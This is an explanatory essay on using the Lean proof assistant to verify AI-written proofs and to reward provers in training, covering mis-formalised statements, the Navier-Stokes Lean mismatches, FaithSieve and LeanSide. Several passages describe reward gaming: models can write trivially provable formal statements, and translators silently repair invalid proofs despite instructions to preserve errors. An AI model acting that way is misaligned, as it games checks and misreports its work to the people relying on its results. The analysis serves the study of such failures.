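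```lean
theorem forward  (A B : Prop) (a : A) (f : A → B) : B := f a
theorem backward (A B : Prop) (b : B) (f : A → B) : A := f b
```

Everything between the name and `:=` belongs to the statement. In the first line, a is a proof of A, f is a proof that A implies B, and the conclusion is B. Lean treats f as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so `f a` is a proof of B. In the second line, f needs a proof of A but b is a proof of B, so Lean reports the mismatch and rejects the line. The mistake resembles the one in the tidy student argument that proved the converse, which half of Selden and Selden's students at first accepted.

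Adding the comment "By a standard argument, A now follows" above the second line would not change the verdict, because Lean ignores comments when it checks a proof. Confident wording or a longer explanation would not change it either.

People and models usually write tactics, which are commands such as "split into cases" or "simplify", and Lean assembles the proof term from them. Lean accepts the theorem only if its core checker, the kernel, confirms that the finished term fits the statement (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *FaithSieve*). Most proofs also draw on Mathlib, a volunteer-maintained library of definitions and proved results.

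An author can still leave a gap by writing `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean provisionally accepts as a proof of anything. The gap affects every result that depends on it. In *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), Venturim, Silva and colleagues describe a lemma that matches the one in the source paper but whose proof relies on an unfinished result elsewhere in the project.

An author can also declare an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Mathlib assumes three standard ones. Adding the backward rule as a fourth would make every statement provable, because with a true statement for B and a false one for A, the rule would prove the false one, and anything follows from a false statement. Lean can list all the axioms a theorem depends on, and any placeholder the theorem relies on also appears in that list.

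### The verdict as a reward

For a fixed formal statement, a developer can give an attempt a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and it contains no placeholder or extra axiom, and 0 otherwise. Unless Lean itself has a fault, this check rejects every invalid formal proof. In the earlier example with 50 valid proofs among 1,000 attempts, most of the proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh would accept are invalid. If all the attempts were written in Lean, the check would accept only the 50 valid ones.

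A model also no longer gains by passing off a flawed proof as correct instead of admitting failure, because both earn zero. Even a small penalty for rejected proofs would make admitting failure the better choice.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one of the Lean provers that Wang and colleagues cite, uses reinforcement learning to break theorems into subgoals. The small version depends on the checker, because when it judged pairs of Lean proofs without it, it nearly always chose the first.

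A model learns nothing from Lean's verdict, or from a judge's, when all its attempts at a problem fail. Lean's verdict also gives it no reason to write concisely. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured the proof terms in 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects. Intermediate claims made the proof term larger in 40 per cent of the proofs, compared with 13 per cent in Mathlib. The measurements don't show whether the reward caused this.

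### A formal statement can say the wrong thing

Lean checks a proof against the formal statement, so the statement has to be a faithful formalisation of what people meant. One wrong symbol can turn a famous open problem into a triviality. Goldbach's conjecture says:

- For every even n greater than 2, there are whole numbers p and q such that p + q = n **and** both are prime.

Suppose the formal version replaces the "and" with an implication:

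- For every even n greater than 2, there are whole numbers p and q such that **if** p + q = n, **then** both are prime.

To prove the second version, take p and q to be 0. Their sum is not n, so the condition fails and the implication is true. Lean would accept this proof, which involves no number theory.

The fault can also lie in a definition, where it is harder to see. An example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. The example then defines r = 1/(n + 1) and claims that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, which is familiar algebra applied to a number that does not exist. Lean still accepts the theorem, because its standard function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when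 the set is empty, so n = 0 and r = 1.

Bastounis and colleagues use a more general version of this example to argue that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their version allows any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, and no program can determine in every case whether a suitable n exists. So no translator can always tell whether a text makes sense, but one could still list the existence of n as a separate claim to be proved. The argument doesn't show how often translators make mistakes on ordinary papers.

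In spring 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 textbooks into 45,000 verified Lean declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote a reader who examined one of the books. Meta claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of that book's target statements, but the reader found none that was accurate. This is one person's assessment of one book, but Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

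A model that writes its own formal statements can raise its reward by making them easier to prove. If the developer sets the statements in advance, the model can't change them, but it can still earn rewards for proving any that are trivial because they contain a mistake.

### An invalid proof with a valid translation

Even when the formal statement is right, a Lean proof of it doesn't show that the written proof is valid. Bastounis and colleagues tested this with the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote an invalid proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and the claim that both factors are non-negative. At x = 0, this product is −1, whereas the original expression is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is non-negative because it multiplies a square by a number that is at least 0.

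They gave the invalid proof to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. It returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation. In another test, it replaced a correct argument about matrices with a different correct one.

This happens because a model usually revises its translation until Lean accepts it. That test does not favour a faithful translation over one that repairs the proof. If the written proof is invalid, only a translation that departs from it can pass.

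A developer who rewarded every written proof whose translation passed would therefore reward the wrong factorisation. A better translator could make this worse, because it could prove more theorems on its own and so produce passing translations for more invalid arguments.

### The Navier-Stokes paper and its Lean code

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI's paper claims that a solution can break down in finite time. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but have found the 166-page manuscript very hard to learn from.

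OpenAI also published Lean code, which it described as a formalisation of the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues compared the code with the paper and examined two mismatches in detail.

The first is in Lemma 8.6, which bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation in terms of a given function. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the function, while the Lean version uses m + 5. The Lean version is weaker because it requires more information about the function for the same conclusion. The difference arises because the paper uses an infinite sum whose terms shrink like 1/|k|³, while the Lean version uses one whose terms shrink like 1/|k|⁴, and the extra power requires an extra derivative.

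The second is an inequality used to show that two solutions must be equal. The paper bounds a pressure term by a measure of how much the two velocities differ. The Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies in space, and its derivation avoids a theorem that the paper cites. It is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment rather than almost every moment. Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare.

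The theorem can still be true despite a mismatch of this kind. Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. They argue that the Lean code supports the theorem but not the paper's argument, which therefore needs the same peer review as any other. Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

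That reply is compatible with the study. If there are two proofs, Lean has checked one and mathematicians have to check the other. In the study, GPT-6 Astra also reported both mismatches when prompts suggested there might be some. Leading questions can produce unfounded objections, but anyone can check these by comparing the formulas.

### Comparing Lean statements with manuscripts

Of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, outside experts worried most about those without a Lean formalisation, but the formalised ones need checking too. In *MechAlign*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 201 main theorems from 173 of OpenAI's Lean projects. Their tool starts from a theorem's statement and collects the definitions that determine its meaning, leaving out the proofs. A language model then compares the statement and definitions with a description in ordinary language and reports a match, a mismatch or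 insufficient evidence.

Their main example is a theorem that a certain shape exists. In the manuscript the shape is two-dimensional, but neither the Lean statement nor the definitions behind it require this. The Lean theorem is therefore weaker, since a three-dimensional example would also satisfy it. OpenAI discloses this omission in its notes. Even so, GPT-6 Astra reported a match when given the whole project, because it concentrated on details of the proof. Shen and colleagues' tool cut the number of declarations to inspect from a possible 4,550 to 24.

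The review is preliminary. Shen and colleagues mostly used descriptions from comments in the Lean files, and nobody had independently checked those descriptions against the manuscripts. A model produced the verdicts, which still need human review. The planned comparison with other methods is unfinished. Shen and colleagues do not report how many of the 201 theorems fail to match, so their work gives no error rate for OpenAI's formalisations.

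Venturim and colleagues had human labels for 98 definitions and results from three papers. One mismatch came from the order of two phrases. In the paper, a single constant works for every set, while in the Lean theorem the constant can differ from set to set. Changing the order can make a true statement false. For example, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others.

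Only seven of the 98 items had a complete and faithful formalisation. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised six of them, but 18 per cent of its reports of a complete formalisation were wrong. GPT-6 Sol made no such mistake, but on average it recognised fewer than four of the seven. Seven is a small sample, but judges of written proofs show the same tension between accepting valid work and rejecting invalid work.

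### Using Lean on single steps

FaithSieve, a system built by Wang and colleagues, is designed to make it harder for a Lean check to miss an error in a written proof. If the written proof goes from A to B and then from B to C, a Lean proof that A implies C doesn't show that either step was valid. FaithSieve therefore splits the written proof into small steps, about 16 on average, and turns the suspicious ones into separate claims. It translates many of these claims into Lean. A model scores each translation for faithfulness, and only translations that pass count as evidence. A proof-search agent then tries to prove or refute each claim within ten minutes. If it runs out of time, the result counts as inconclusive, not as an error.

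Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 both inside FaithSieve and as an ordinary judge. The last column gives the share of proofs for which the system either found the first wrong step or correctly reported that there was none:

| Test and judge | Acceptance rate | Rejection rate | Exact verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, direct | 78% | 96% | 72% |
| Olympiad, FaithSieve | 91% | 96% | 81% |
| University, direct | 83% | 94% | 75% |
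| University, FaithSieve | 93% | 91% | 85% |

FaithSieve wrongly rejected far fewer valid proofs, while catching the same number of invalid ones in the first test and two fewer in the second. The high rejection rates for invalid proofs are probably partly due to the proofs coming from GPT-4o, a much older model. They don't show how the system would handle the better-hidden errors of a current prover.

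The faithfulness check was essential. When Wang and colleagues relaxed it, the share of exact verdicts on the olympiad proofs fell to 71 per cent, slightly below the share for direct judging. But the check is far from reliable. In an audit of 135 translated claims, experts found 20 unfaithful ones, 13 of which the check had passed. Some were trivial, some had extra assumptions and some proved less than the original step claimed.

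### When correct student proofs fail

Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026; not the Guo and colleagues who catalogued errors in model-written proofs) tried a similar approach in a university linear algebra course with *LeanSide*. Students submit proofs in ordinary language, and LeanSide translates each assertion into Lean with `sorry` in place of its proof. A second model then tries to replace each `sorry` with a proof. LeanSide also translates the Lean statements back into ordinary language so that students can check whether they match what they meant.

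Experts assessed 137 proofs from the study sessions. Of these, 56 were fully correct, 57 contained a wrong step and 24 were incomplete but otherwise correct. LeanSide seldom accepted a wrong or incomplete proof. But it marked 11 of the 56 correct proofs as containing an error and another four as incomplete, so it accepted only 73 per cent of the correct proofs.

Some correct steps failed because they followed an unusual route that the system's library of prepared lemmas did not cover. Others failed because the student had not stated the dimensions of a matrix, which a human reader would have inferred. Guo and colleagues chose fast models to keep waiting times short, and they expect stronger models to accept more correct proofs.

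The model also corrected some mistakes while translating. Experts judged the translations of 22 of 117 wrong steps to be unfaithful, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct steps. Often the student had left out a matrix transpose, which made a multiplication impossible. Lean would not accept even the statement of such a step, so the model corrected it despite instructions to preserve errors. ChatGPT had also corrected the wrong factorisation.

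Students noticed most of these changes by comparing the translation with what they had written. A few missed a change because the step had a green mark beside it. A prover in training would be rewarded for such a step and would have no incentive to flag the change.

### What formal checking costs and covers

FaithSieve used about 125,000 tokens per problem with GPT-5.4, compared with about 900 for direct judging. In a test on simpler reasoning tasks with a small Qwen model, Wang and colleagues used as many tokens as FaithSieve to generate 241 direct verdicts, then took the most common one. That verdict was right 51 per cent of the time and FaithSieve 61 per cent, so the extra tokens alone don't explain the improvement.

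Token use matters more in training, where a run with 1,000 problems and 160 attempts at each produces 160,000 proofs. At these rates, direct judging would use about 150 million tokens and FaithSieve about 20 billion.

If the prover writes in Lean from the start, the developer does not need to translate the attempts. People can compare each of the 1,000 formal statements with its original once, and Lean can then check all 160,000 attempts without a language model. But the prover has more to write, as Klowden and Tao's estimate of the effort of formalisation suggests. Bastounis and colleagues report that Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's last theorem took 13 million lines of Lean.

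A prose judge can give a verdict on a proof in any field, but Lean needs a formal definition of every object in the proof. Wang and colleagues use olympiad problems only from algebra and number theory, and leave geometry and combinatorics to future work. LeanSide marked 11 correct proofs as containing an error, so a failed check is weak evidence against a written proof.

During training, the developer must decide what reward to give when a check is inconclusive. A reward of zero penalises valid proofs in subjects that Lean's libraries barely cover, and may steer the model towards better-covered subjects. Using a prose judge for these cases avoids that penalty, but proofs with flaws that the judge tends to miss can then be rewarded again.
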